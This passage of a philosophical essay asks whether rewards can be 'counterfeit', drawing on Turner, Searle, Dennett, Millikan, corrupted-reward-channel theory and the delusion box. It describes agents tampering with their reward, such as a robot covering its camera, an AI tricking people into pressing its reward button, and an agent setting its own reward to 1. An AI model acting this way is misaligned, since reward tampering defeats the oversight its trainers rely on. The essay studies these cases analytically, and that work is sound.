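Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, agrees that agents needn't pursue reward, but describes reward as a cause that shapes the agent and doesn't suggest that it is evidence of something else the agent pursues. On this view, reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the decisions that led to it, even if those decisions weren't aimed at reward.

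Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Later, the robot works out what the button does. Turner asks why it would want to press the button itself. Training has made it care about putting rubbish away, and pressing the button would only make it more inclined to press again. A robot that wanted to keep putting rubbish away would have a reason to leave the button alone.

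Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will eventually maximise its reward, but Turner points out that they depend on very thorough exploration. If they applied to people, anyone who would find a drug rewarding enough would be certain to cross the world to take it. Real learners don't try everything, because many possible actions would kill them.

Turner allows for exceptions. If someone eats a pizza because they expect it to be rewarding, the reward will strengthen that motive, and they may come to care more about reward itself. Turner used to think a machine was unlikely to have such thoughts early in training, but no longer makes that argument about language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

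De Font-Reaulx accepts that agents don't usually learn to pursue reward as such, but doubts that shaping is all that reward does. An animal that keeps learning has to choose between food it knows and food it has never tried. De Font-Reaulx argues that it needs some common measure of success to make this choice. If so, its reward signals can still be accurate or inaccurate.

If reward only shapes the learner, it has no content and can't mislead anyone. A reward from an electrode changes the learner just as one from food does. We can still object to what a reward produces, such as a habit that the trainer didn't want or one that undermines what the agent already cares about. But an untampered reward can produce those habits too, and an artificial one can produce a good habit. In Steinberg and colleagues' blocking experiment, rats learned from an artificial signal that a light went with sugar,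 which was true. On Turner's view, that association was not counterfeit.

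## Whether the distinction depends on an observer

When de Font-Reaulx described two interpretations of reward, Byrnes asked who was doing the interpreting. The same question applies to all four accounts. A sweet pellet with no nourishment gives a bird a counterfeit reward if the signal stands for nourishment and a genuine one if it stands for sweetness, so the difference can seem to depend on how someone chooses to describe the bird. Armstrong drew a similar conclusion from the button that an AI tricks people into pressing.

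People who call a distinction "observer-relative" may mean any of four things:

- The distinction is relational. Whether a reward is genuine depends on how the signal stands to other things, such as its cause or its history.
- It is relative to a chosen goal. Bottle caps are useless for jam but fine for a collage, so we have to pick a goal before we can say whether the mechanical bird has succeeded.
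- It depends on what some mind wants or intends. If the engineer had wanted something else, different rewards would have been genuine.
- It depends on how an interpreter describes the learner. Two people could describe it differently, and nothing about the learner or its history would make either of them wrong.

An argument for one of these claims can easily sound like an argument for another. But an observer can still be wrong about a distinction that depends on things outside the learner, or even on somebody's wishes.

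### A perfect forgery

A forger breaks into a central bank and prints one extra note with the bank's own plates, ink and paper. An expert who examines the note may find nothing wrong with it. If somebody shuffles it into a stack of official notes, perhaps nobody will ever pick it out again. The stack still contains one forged note, because losing track of it doesn't change where it came from.

Many plain facts are relational in this way. A lump of iron is a meteorite only if it fell from space, and a lump with the same composition from a foundry isn't one. There were meteorites long before there was anyone to recognise them. Similarly, two birds might have identical reward signals, one caused by a pellet and the other by an electrode. A recording of the signals wouldn't show which bird had eaten, but only one of them has. (Whether either bird could tell is a separate question.)

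Unlike meteorites, banknotes also depend on minds. A banknote is money only because people accept it as money, not because of any physical property of the paper (Times Higher Education, *To know for a fact*, 1995). Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, uses such cases to separate two senses of "subjective". A judgement is subjective if its truth depends on people's attitudes, like the judgement that Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens. A thing exists subjectively if it couldn't exist without a mind, like a pain, but it can still be a fact that someone has a pain in their lower back.

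That the note is forged is a plain fact of the same kind. Forgeries wouldn't exist without people and their banks, but a shopkeeper who takes the note for a real one is mistaken. So is anyone else who does, even if the note circulates for years, because people have agreed to accept only notes that the bank issued.

### Searle on what hearts are for

Searle nevertheless gives a strong argument that the difference between genuine and counterfeit reward depends on us, at least if that difference rests on functions. Searle holds that hearts would pump blood and keep animals alive even if nobody had ever thought about it. But when we say that pumping blood is the heart's function, we add that the heart is supposed to do it, and Searle thinks we can add this only because we value survival. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function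 would be to thump, and louder hearts would be better. If we valued death above everything, the function of cancer would be to hasten it.

On Searle's view, biologists discover functions, but only after taking survival and reproduction as their standard. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, an analysis of his theory, points out that the theory treats organs and tools alike, since somebody has to assign the functions of both.

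For the bird, the natural facts would be that food and sweeteners cause the signal and that the signal changes what the bird does next. We would add that the signal is supposed to indicate nourishment, because we value the bird's survival. Someone who cared only about the bird's enjoyment could add that it is supposed to indicate sweetness, without getting any of these facts wrong. The bird couldn't settle the matter either. Searle holds that a mental state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. A bird may consciously want food, but it doesn't seem able to be conscious of a burst of dopamine.

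A defender of the function account would reply that a thing's history determines its function, whatever we value. Searle has three objections. Pumping blood would still be the heart's function if Darwin's theory turned out to be false. Colds exist partly because they spread germs, but spreading germs isn't their function. And causal history can't explain why we call some hearts better than others.

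These objections concern the ordinary meaning of "function", and Searle accepts that Millikan may introduce a technical term with a different meaning. The function account needs only the technical term. On that account, a reward is counterfeit when the signal fires without the condition that explains why selection preserved such signals. That explanation concerns the past, so it wouldn't change if people suddenly began to value thumping noises. Neander's definition also excludes colds, because it covers only the parts that a creature inherits. As for better and worse hearts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these theories use "norms" that describe without prescribing. Calling a heart defective means that it can't do what selection favoured earlier hearts for doing, which doesn't imply that anyone ought to repair it.

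Searle would answer that such functions are only causes that we call functions. The function account can accept this. Our values may determine whether a counterfeit reward is bad, but they don't determine whether it is counterfeit unless "counterfeit" simply means "bad".

Searle's "observers" also include a thing's makers, designers, owners, buyers and sellers. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* accepts that people deliberately shape screwdrivers to turn screws, but it calls Searle's further claim that being a screwdriver is observer-relative "either false or trivial". The claim does seem less striking once we separate makers from onlookers. Whether something is a screwdriver may depend on its maker's intention, but a passer-by who takes it for a chisel is wrong.

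### A coin machine in Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further than Searle by applying the point to minds themselves. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) begins with the part of an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters, which Dennett calls a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is slang for 25 cents. A quarter puts the device into a state that we can call Q, and so does a good enough metal slug. This is a simple case of the disjunction problem, because nothing inside the device makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs. Entering Q in response to a slug counts as a mistake only because the people who built and use the machine want quarters.

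Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued quarter-balboas struck from the same metal stock as American quarters, and standard vending machines react the same way to both. A quarter-balboa that sets off Q is a kind of slug in the United States but the right coin in Panama, where the American quarter is the slug, even though the inside of the device is the same in both countries.

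The first coin in Panama is a harder case. Suppose the device has already served for ten years. When it accepts its first quarter-balboa, has it correctly detected a quarter-balboa or mistaken one for a quarter? Dennett thinks the answer depends on how the device got to Panama. If the local holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct, even if nobody has reset its counter. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will mean something once somebody puts it to use.

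The example shows that the meaning of Q is relational and depends on what people intend, but it doesn't yet show that the meaning depends on an interpreter. If the franchise-holder chose the device to collect quarter-balboas, a tourist who thinks it is there to collect quarters is mistaken.

### From the machine to the animal

When Dennett raised the vending machine in a discussion with Fodor, Fodor called it irrelevant, because machines have only the meaning that people lend them. In Dennett's reply, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 and build a robot to carry and protect it. You will be unconscious, so the robot must find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots without your help. It may take up projects that you would have hated. If Fodor is right about machines, everything this robot sees and plans has only borrowed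 meaning, however clever it becomes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes animals similarly, as machines that protect their genes. If the robot's meaning is borrowed from you, yours seems to be borrowed from evolution.

Dennett's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The state of the coin machine means whatever people selected it to detect.
2. Natural selection chose the states of animals, much as the franchise-holder chose the machine.
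3. So an animal's states mean whatever natural selection chose them to detect.
4. Natural selection has no plans and keeps no record of its reasons.
5. So if two accounts of what it chose a state for are equally well supported, there is no further fact that makes one of them correct.

Dennett gives the example of the special brain wiring that animals, from fish to people, have for detecting left-right symmetry. Few things in nature have that symmetry except another animal facing you, so the signal could mean either that there is a symmetrical pattern or that something is looking at you. If a fish prepares to flee from a symmetrical piece of litter, it has made a mistake only if the signal means that something is looking at it. Dennett thinks we can ask which description makes better sense of what the wiring does for the fish, but that there is nothing deeper to discover. We face a similar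 choice about whether the bird's reward signal means sweetness or calories.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, doubts that natural selection can play the role of the franchise-holder. A programmer's design explains why a program has the states it has, so natural selection would have to help explain why we have ours. Elliott Sober argues that it can't, because selection only eliminates individuals. Suppose a mutation lets one of a bird's two chicks taste sugar, and the other chick dies young. The survivor later has a daughter who can also taste sugar. The daughter has this ability because she inherited the mutation, and she would have had it even if her mother's sibling had lived.

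Neander replies that selection over many generations does help explain such traits. Nanay objects that Dennett's argument works only if he takes a side in this dispute. The function account may require less, because Neander's definition requires only that the signal's effect led selection to favour the genes for it, and eliminating their rivals is one way of favouring them.

### The realist reply

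Millikan agrees with Dennett about the coin machine and the importance of natural selection, but disagrees with his conclusion. Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies that "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history". Suppose the bird's ancestors came to like sweetness during a run of hungry winters, when those that ate sweet fruit survived on its calories. Even if this left no fossil evidence and no biologist ever guessed it, it would still have happened, and on the function account it would still determine which of the bird's rewards are genuine.

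Dennett's doubts draw partly on earlier work about interpreting people. If a man carries an umbrella on a bright day, we can suppose that he expects rain and wants to stay dry, or that he expects sun and wants shade. We can make up for a change in the belief by changing the desire, so his behaviour may never single out one interpretation. Millikan argues that natural selection can't be unclear in this way, because it has no beliefs or desires for us to adjust. Any uncertainty about one trait's function is limited to that trait.

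Millikan accepts that there are real uncertainties of this local kind. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. If selection similarly pulled a sense organ towards two slightly different kinds of information, its signals might be ambiguous. It is also vague whether a frog survives because it swallows a fly, some nutrition or certain protein molecules, and Millikan doubts that any principle could remove the vagueness. A realist only needs there to be a fact about which states have a definite meaning, which have an unclear one and which have none.

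Dennett thinks history can't do even this much. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a terrible one that is also a superb paperweight. Dennett doesn't think the maker's intention settles that it is a watch, because he regards that intention as one more event in the object's past, which needs interpreting like any other. He thinks we do better to look at what the object is good at. For example, the panda's "thumb" began as a wrist bone, but we call it a thumb because it does a thumb's job so well.

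This test gives an awkward result for reward. The cleaning robot that covers its camera is far better at producing blank pictures than at cleaning floors. If we judge by what it is good at, its reward signal seems to be for blank pictures, which would make its rewards genuine.

The unclear cases also don't show that function depends on an observer. There may be no fact about whether a man with a little hair is bald, but a man with a full head of hair doesn't become bald because someone calls him bald. Interpreters may likewise be free to choose between sweetness and calories, but they would be wrong to choose electric current, because no wild bird's ancestors survived by finding it. We would have to accept Dennett's view that we can't speak of functions without treating evolution as if it had reasons to make function depend on an interpreter in every case. Millikan thinks biologists can find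 nature's designs without doing this, and the heart supports her view, because we can say which of its effects kept animals alive without imagining that anything wanted them to live.

### Original meaning and intrinsic meaning

A comment on Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* separates two ideas that people in this debate often confuse. Meaning is original if it wasn't produced by anything that already had meaning. It is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

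A shopping list has neither a genuine nor a counterfeit reward association. Its marks got their meaning from the shopper's thoughts, and they mean "milk" only to people who read them that way. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* similarly says that a false sentence on Wikipedia misrepresents the world only through its readers. It adds that a program that labels a raccoon as a cat may be wrong only by our standard, not by its own.

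The robot that guards the sleeper in the capsule seems different. Its meanings aren't original, because they come from the sleeper's purposes. But the sleeper is unconscious, and after 300 years perhaps nobody else knows that the robot exists. If its sensors report a source of energy where there is none, it will drive there and run out of power. The report is false even though nobody is there to interpret it. A candle that you light from another candle gets its flame from the first one, but goes on burning if you blow the first one out. An artefact could similarly get its meaning from someone else and then keep it without anyone's help, so that its meaning is intrinsic but not original. (Searle would disagree, since he thinks an artefact's functions always remain relative to its makers and users.)

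Meaning could also be original without being intrinsic. Dennett says that if anything has original meaning, it is natural selection, which didn't get its purposes from anything else. But on his view we find those purposes only by treating natural selection as if it had reasons, so they depend on an interpreter.

Demski suspects that there is no original meaning to find. The question still matters to anyone who wants to explain minds by their functions, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an explanation is circular if the functions depend on other minds. If Searle is right that functions come from our values, we can't use functions to explain how our brains came to value anything. But a reward can be counterfeit without original meaning. The mechanical bird's signal stands for berries because of its engineer. If that meaning is intrinsic, a bottle cap triggers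 a counterfeit reward even after the engineer has died and a museum has labelled the bird a litter collector.

### What each account implies

| Account | Relational? | Relative to a chosen goal? | Depends on what a mind wants or intends? | Depends on an interpreter's description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Intent | Yes | Only if designers disagree | Yes | No |
| Function | Yes | No | Only for artefacts | No, unless Dennett is right |
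| Evidence | Yes | No | Yes | No |

On the causal account, somebody has to choose the target property, just as somebody has to decide whether a tube of mercury measures temperature or pressure. Once that is chosen, whether food caused the signal doesn't depend on an observer. Dretske's original definition of information did depend on a mind because it included what the receiver already knew, so the same signal could carry information for one receiver and none for another. His later version replaces the receiver's knowledge with background conditions, such as an intact nerve, though we still have some choice about which conditions to include.

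The intent account depends on the designer's mind. Searle points out that although a screwdriver is observer-relative, people's attitudes to it are facts about those people. An engineer's private wish for berries is likewise a fact about the engineer, and everyone else could be wrong about it. "The eye of the beholder" is therefore a slightly misleading description of Armstrong's button, because the verdict depends on what the designers want, not on who is watching. We have to choose a goal only when two designers with equal authority want different things.

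If Millikan is right about history, the function account makes the distinction only relational for a wild bird. For a machine, the relevant history includes what its designers chose and why, so their intentions matter too. If Searle is right, every function is also relative to a goal that we value.

The evidence account depends on whatever determines the latent value, which is the principal's utility function in Everitt and Hutter's model and the learner's own values in Wentworth and Lorell's account. Wentworth and Lorell's version therefore depends on a mind but not on an observer. In their account, the learner's values are whatever best explains its reward signals, and a rat's signals might fit "it values food" and "it values current" equally well. There would then be no fact about whether the current was a counterfeit reward, and an observer's preference for one description couldn't create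 such a fact.

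## Whether the agent could tell from the inside

The difference between genuine and counterfeit reward can depend on an observer's wishes and still be easy for the learner to discover. If the mechanical bird understands speech, its engineer can tell it, "I want berries for jam", and it then knows that bottle caps bring counterfeit rewards. Armstrong's button can give the impression that a learner could never detect such a difference, because the AI does exactly the same thing whether it tricks a tester or an inspector. A difference can also be hidden without depending on an observer, as with the forged banknote that nobody can pick out of the stack.

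So what a learner can find out is a separate question, and the answer depends on what evidence reaches it.

### A robot in the shower

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In their model, every state of the world, s, has a true reward, but the robot receives only

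observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

where C is a "corruption function". In the kitchen, C might leave every reward unchanged, while in the shower it turns every reward into 1. The robot always knows which state it is in, but it never sees the true reward.

Suppose the robot can spend each minute either in the shower (state A), where it observes a reward of 1, or baking cakes in the kitchen (state B), where it observes 0.6. In one world, its sensor works and both rewards are real. In another, the shower has broken the sensor and A's true reward is 0, though B's is still 0.6. However long the robot goes back and forth, its record of states and observed rewards will be the same in both worlds, so any policy (a rule for choosing actions from past experience) will make the same choices in both.

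Everitt and colleagues measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls below that of the best policy for that world. If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its regret per minute is 0.4(1 − p) in the first world and 0.6p in the second.

| Policy | Regret if the shower's reward is real | Regret if it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the shower | 0 | 0.6 |
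| Always in the kitchen | 0.4 | 0 |
| 40% of the time in the shower | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The last policy has the smallest worst-case regret, but no policy does well in both worlds. Treating the reward as evidence doesn't help either. In both worlds, the robot is certain to receive a reward of 1 in the shower, so Bayes's rule leaves its belief unchanged. The robot should shower if it thinks the shower's reward is more than 60% likely to be real, but nothing it observes can change its estimate.

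Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the agent can't rule out any assignment of true rewards to states or any corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r. The mirror world has a different corruption function, which makes the observations the same in both. In the mirror of the robot's first world, the shower has a true reward of 0 and the kitchen 0.4. Each state's two true rewards add up to 1, so whatever the robot does, it collects a total of 1 per minute across the two worlds. The best policies for the two worlds would collect 1 and 0.4, for a total of 1.4. The robot's two regrets therefore add up to 0.4, so at least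 one must be 0.2 or more. The factor of a half comes from comparing this 0.2 with the regret of the worst policy for either world, which is 0.4.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if any reward might be corrupt in any way, observed rewards have no connection with true ones. But a real robot would probably know something about what breaks sensors.

But a little knowledge may not be enough. A second result concerns an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise true reward. The result assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward. After exploring, the agent settles on one state. Everything it has observed may be consistent with that state being almost worthless and a state that looked poor being the best. With 100 states that might be corrupt,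 the agent can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 at every step, even if only two of them are corrupt. This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that such agents usually fail.

An agent can also limit its losses without knowing which rewards are counterfeit. Everitt and colleagues describe one that picks at random from all the states with a high observed reward, instead of going to the highest. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, its average regret under the same easy conditions is no more than about 0.06 per step.

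### Asking someone in the kitchen

The robot can learn about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work. It could tell the two worlds apart if it could learn about one state while in another. For example, it could stay in the kitchen and ask a person whether its showers are any use. If it hears correctly in the kitchen, it will hear yes in one world and no in the other.

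Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, and show that it can work even when the robot doesn't know which places are safe. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room corrupts what it learns there. In both rooms, it hears that the first room is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. This must be true, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt. An ordinary reward learner would observe only a 0 in the first room and a 1 in the second. It could rule out the exact reverse, which would also require two corrupt rooms, but not the other three possibilities.

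Suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can always get from any state to any other. It can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states. If at most one state is corrupt, three are enough, because at least two of the three reports must be right and correct reports always agree, so the agent can go with the majority.

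People seem to have feedback of this kind. Everitt and colleagues suggest that we learn our values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from our parents' judgements. Someone who has never taken a drug can learn from other people that it isn't worth taking.

However, this information also has to reach the agent through some channel. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that learns values from stories and finds a place where every story it hears is about its own greatness. If every place misreports in the same way, a majority vote won't reveal the error. The engineer's remark about jam therefore helps the mechanical bird only if the bird has some reason to trust its microphone.

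### What never reaches the senses

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) look for the limits on what any agent could learn, however intelligent. The practical use they have in mind is testing AI systems in simulated worlds before release. They start from the philosophical thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which receives plausible sensations from a computer and may be unable to tell that it has no body.

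From the agent's side, a world consists of the actions it can take, the outcomes it receives (which can include a reward), and the probability of each series of outcomes given each series of actions. Rosas and colleagues call these together the interface. Many different worlds can share an interface, and no agent can tell them apart.

They also describe a way to find what an agent could learn through a given interface. They treat two histories of actions and outcomes as the same state if both lead to the same predictions, whatever the agent does next. Merging all such histories gives the smallest model that predicts the future using only the past, which they call the ε-transducer.

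Suppose a programmer simulates the bird's yard and keeps a hidden note of whether each pellet is nourishing. If the note never affects what the bird sees, feels or receives as reward, it is not part of the merged model, and the bird could never discover it. But if a worthless pellet leaves the bird weaker an hour later, the difference affects what the bird experiences, and a clever enough bird could learn about it.

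This makes some counterfeit rewards much easier to detect than others. In the robot's two worlds, the shower's true reward affected only the robot's score. Nourishment has other effects. A bird that eats glass beads loses weight and gets hungrier, so it could notice that the beads never relieve its hunger. A bird that learned only by the temporal-difference rule would miss this clue unless hunger also changed its reward signal. By contrast, an engineer's private wish for berries might not affect the mechanical bird at all.

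### The delusion box

An agent may also know exactly where its reward comes from and not mind. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the delusion box, which Hibbard later compared to the electrode in Olds and Milner's rat. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an action and writes a small program for the box, which can change what the agent observes next. At first, the box changes nothing.

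Ring and Orseau consider four ideal agents with unlimited computing power. They differ in what they are trying to get.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The highest total reward | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Produces those observations directly |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
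| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and suppose that in a world with a box, it would get an average reward of 0.6 without using it. If the agent tries to use the box, its expected reward is at least P. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most 0.6P + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. Trying to use the box is better once P is above 1/1.4, or about 71%.

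The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it learns most when its expectations turn out to be wrong. The box can show it only the output of a program that it wrote itself, while hiding a world that it still has more to learn about. (Ring and Orseau offer informal arguments for these results, and the one about knowledge strictly covers an agent that already knows how its environment works.)

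The reward-seeking agent isn't deceived, because it changes only the reward and can still see the world as it is. Ring and Orseau also consider a version in which the world can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the ideal reward-seeker then behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive, so it has good reason to watch for danger. They comment that "from the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job". The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do stop seeing the world as it is, because they have to replace their observations, but they too choose to do it.

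Hibbard proposes that an agent should value what its model of the world implies is happening rather than its sensory input. Such an agent would have no reason to use the box. It would need an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that agents without one will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. The argument is reasonable, but the house robot could model ordinary objects like these accurately and still be unable to tell whether its shower reward was real.

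An agent can also learn about its own reward signal without starting to want it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. Because candy already predicts it, there is no prediction error left to make the signals desirable. This is the blocking effect again, with candy as the tone and the brain signals as the light. Byrnes expects that agents like us will often have a weak drive to wirehead (wanting more reward when other things are equal), as opposed to a strong one (caring about nothing else).

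### Knowing what your own reward is about

To tell whether its reward is counterfeit, an agent might first need to know what the reward stands for. On the function account this depends on the past, and on the intent account it depends on somebody else's intentions. The bird can't learn about either by examining its own signals.

Philosophers have a similar problem about thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) explains it with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps are filled with XYZ, a different liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water. When Oscar on Earth thinks about "water", he is thinking about H₂O, while his double on Twin Earth is thinking about XYZ. Yet the two could be alike on the inside, if we ignore the water in their bodies. Externalism is the view that what we think depends partly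 on our surroundings. In a real example, "chicory" in American English means what "endive" means in British English, and vice versa, so an American and a Briton who can't tell the two plants apart might be thinking about different plants when both say "chicory is delicious".

Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, asks how Oscar could then know what he is thinking. We don't normally work out our own thoughts from evidence, as we do with other people's. But if a thought's content depends on its relations to the world, looking inward won't reveal it. Boghossian regards this as a paradox, in which reasonable assumptions lead to a conclusion nobody can accept, rather than as proof that we are ignorant of our own minds.

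He also warns against reaching that conclusion too quickly. You can know by looking that you have a dime in your hand, without checking the neighbourhood for counterfeiters or being able to recognise every possible fake. You only have to rule out the relevant alternatives. Twin Earth normally isn't one, and neither is an electrode in the case of a wild bird.

Boghossian therefore turns to a case where the alternative is relevant. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. He notices nothing and carries on as usual. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O, but after he has spent long enough drinking XYZ and talking about it with the locals, it refers to XYZ. The argument then runs:

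1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows today whatever he knew last year.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He doesn't know today that last year's thoughts were about H₂O.
4. So he didn't know it last year either.

According to one reply in MIT lecture slides, Oscar could have a perfectly good memory by ordinary standards and still lose some information in the switch, whether or not we call that forgetting.

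On the version of the intent account that allows a change of purpose, the mechanical bird undergoes a similar switch when its engineer gives up collage but keeps the reward running to get berries. If asked, the bird would wrongly say that its reward still stood for the same thing as last summer.

Tyler Burge has an influential answer to the problem about thoughts. Suppose Oscar thinks, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." He can't be wrong, because having this thought includes thinking that water is wet. On Twin Earth, both parts of the thought would be about XYZ, so they would still match. Oscar needn't know any chemistry to know what he is thinking. According to the Notre Dame course handout *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), Burge thinks people can have knowledge without first knowing the conditions that make it possible.

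According to the same handout, Boghossian found that this answer works for what Oscar is thinking now, but not for his lasting beliefs and desires, his fears, or what he thought last year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes the worry that such knowledge is "hollow" because it doesn't protect Oscar from simple errors of logic. He might remember that "water" once put out a fire on Earth, notice "water" in front of him now, and conclude that the same kind of liquid put out the fire. He would know each thought as he had it, but not notice that the two thoughts were about different liquids.

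Burge's answer is even less use to the bird, because a burst of dopamine isn't a thought that the bird can think about in this self-confirming way. A talking bird could correctly say, "This reward stands for whatever it stands for," but that wouldn't help it know whether to collect bottle caps.

It would also be strange if the bird could tell by reflection alone what its signal stood for. Externalism and Self-Knowledge describes an argument that externalism would let Oscar prove too much. If he could know by reflection both that he was thinking about water and that nobody can think about water unless there is some, he could prove, without looking, that water exists. On the function account, a bird able to reason could similarly conclude that its ancestors ate sweet food, because its reward stands for nourishment and a signal stands for nourishment only if it helped to feed the bird's ancestors.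 Many externalists reply that Oscar can't know the second premise by reflection, since it isn't obvious that thinking about water requires water. The bird would likewise need evidence about its ancestors.

An agent can sometimes tell that its reward is counterfeit without knowing what the reward stands for. This is the reverse of Oscar's situation, since he can know what he is thinking and still be wrong about whether there is water in his glass. A bird that finds a wire in its head and an empty dish in front of it can conclude that its reward is counterfeit even if it doesn't know whether the signal stands for sweetness, calories or offspring, because the dish contains none of them. It needs to know what the signal stands for only in cases like the sweet pellet without calories.

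### Half a television picture

Wentworth and Lorell think people already detect counterfeit rewards in roughly this way. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they return to the television that shows an unfamiliar object and suppose that the left half of the screen suddenly turns blue. It is much more likely that the television has failed than that half the object has become a blue square, because televisions often break by turning a large block of the screen a single colour. Wentworth and Lorell apply similar reasoning to a drug rush. Drugs are a well-known way to interfere with reward signals, so the drug is a better explanation for the rush than a sudden change in the person's values.

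Suppose someone takes a pill at a party and soon feels that the wallpaper is the most wonderful thing in the world. If such pills have that effect half the time, and people come to adore wallpaper without a pill on one evening in 10,000, then the pill is about 5,000 times more likely than a change of values to have caused the feeling.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, which covers agents that can't rule out any kind of corruption. Besides the reward signal, the person has some knowledge of how such signals go wrong. The house robot could use similar knowledge. If it read in a manual that showers ruin nine reward sensors out of ten, it could put the chance that its shower reward was real at 0.1. That is well below the 0.6 needed to justify a shower, so it would go back to its cakes.

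Someone who had never heard of drugs, or whose drug acted slowly, would have more trouble recognizing a counterfeit reward. Wentworth and Lorell count ageing and pregnancy as real changes in values, because the body goes on producing different reward signals for a long time. But heroin can also change a person's desires for years. One commenter suggests that people develop a sense of which changes are legitimate, so they accept the sexual desires of puberty and reject an addiction to heroin. Both have partly chemical causes, so finding a chemical cause isn't enough to show that a reward is counterfeit.

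Another commenter asks what would happen if you lost all your reward signals and received a controller that let you program new ones. You could give yourself back your disgust at eating bugs, or make yourself love them. It is hard to see how signals you had written yourself could be evidence about your values. The reply compares the brain to a messaging app that normally relies on its main database, but if that is wiped, the owner can restore it from a temporary copy. Similarly, you could restore your reward signals from what you remember of your values.

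If so, memory can also help in the pill case. Your memory of what you thought of the wallpaper before the party is a second source of information, a little like the report from the kitchen. It helps only if the pill hasn't changed your memories and you still trust the judgment you had that afternoon.

### Disowning a craving

Byrnes disagrees with Wentworth and Lorell about what happens when people reject a drug's pull. In the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, he points out that some people don't think of a drug as interfering with their rewards. They say they like it and that it's awesome.

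Byrnes distinguishes the drug itself from the idea of "myself pursuing the drug", either of which can seem good or bad to a person. To an enthusiastic user, both seem good. A reluctant user finds the drug appealing but dislikes the thought of being someone who pursues it, perhaps because of what other people would think. Byrnes thinks this dislike leads the reluctant user to treat the craving as an intrusion from outside. Wentworth and Lorell think we disown a signal because we notice it is faulty, whereas Byrnes thinks we disown it because the wanting feels bad, and then describe it as faulty.

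His example is an allergy pill that makes you more and more tired. At first you may blame the pill and try to keep working. Eventually you may decide that you don't care about your work or your New Year's resolutions and just want to go to bed. The pill has been causing the tiredness all along, and you may have known this from the start, but you now treat the tiredness as your own wish.

A reply in the same discussion treats the two views as compatible. The brain's model of the world includes a model of the self, so the brain can learn one value for the drug and another for pursuing it. This allows for Byrnes's distinction but doesn't settle whether the detection or the discomfort comes first.

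We could try to find out by changing what people know about a drug without changing what their friends think of it, and vice versa. If people disown a craving because they have detected a fault, then teaching them how the drug works should make them more likely to disown the craving, even among friends who approve of the drug. If Byrnes is right, a change in their friends' attitudes should matter even when they learn nothing new about the drug. Some enthusiastic users already know that the drug acts on their brains, which suggests that this knowledge alone isn't enough to make people disown a craving.

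A person can know that a drug is causing their pleasure and still want more of it, much as the reward-seeking agent can knowingly use its delusion box. People can also disown genuine rewards. A hungry person on a strict diet may regard the pleasure of a good meal as an outside temptation, even though the food is real and their body needs it. Their discomfort is some evidence of who they want to be, but very little evidence of whether the food is nourishing.

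## What happens when a language model is told an exploit is allowed

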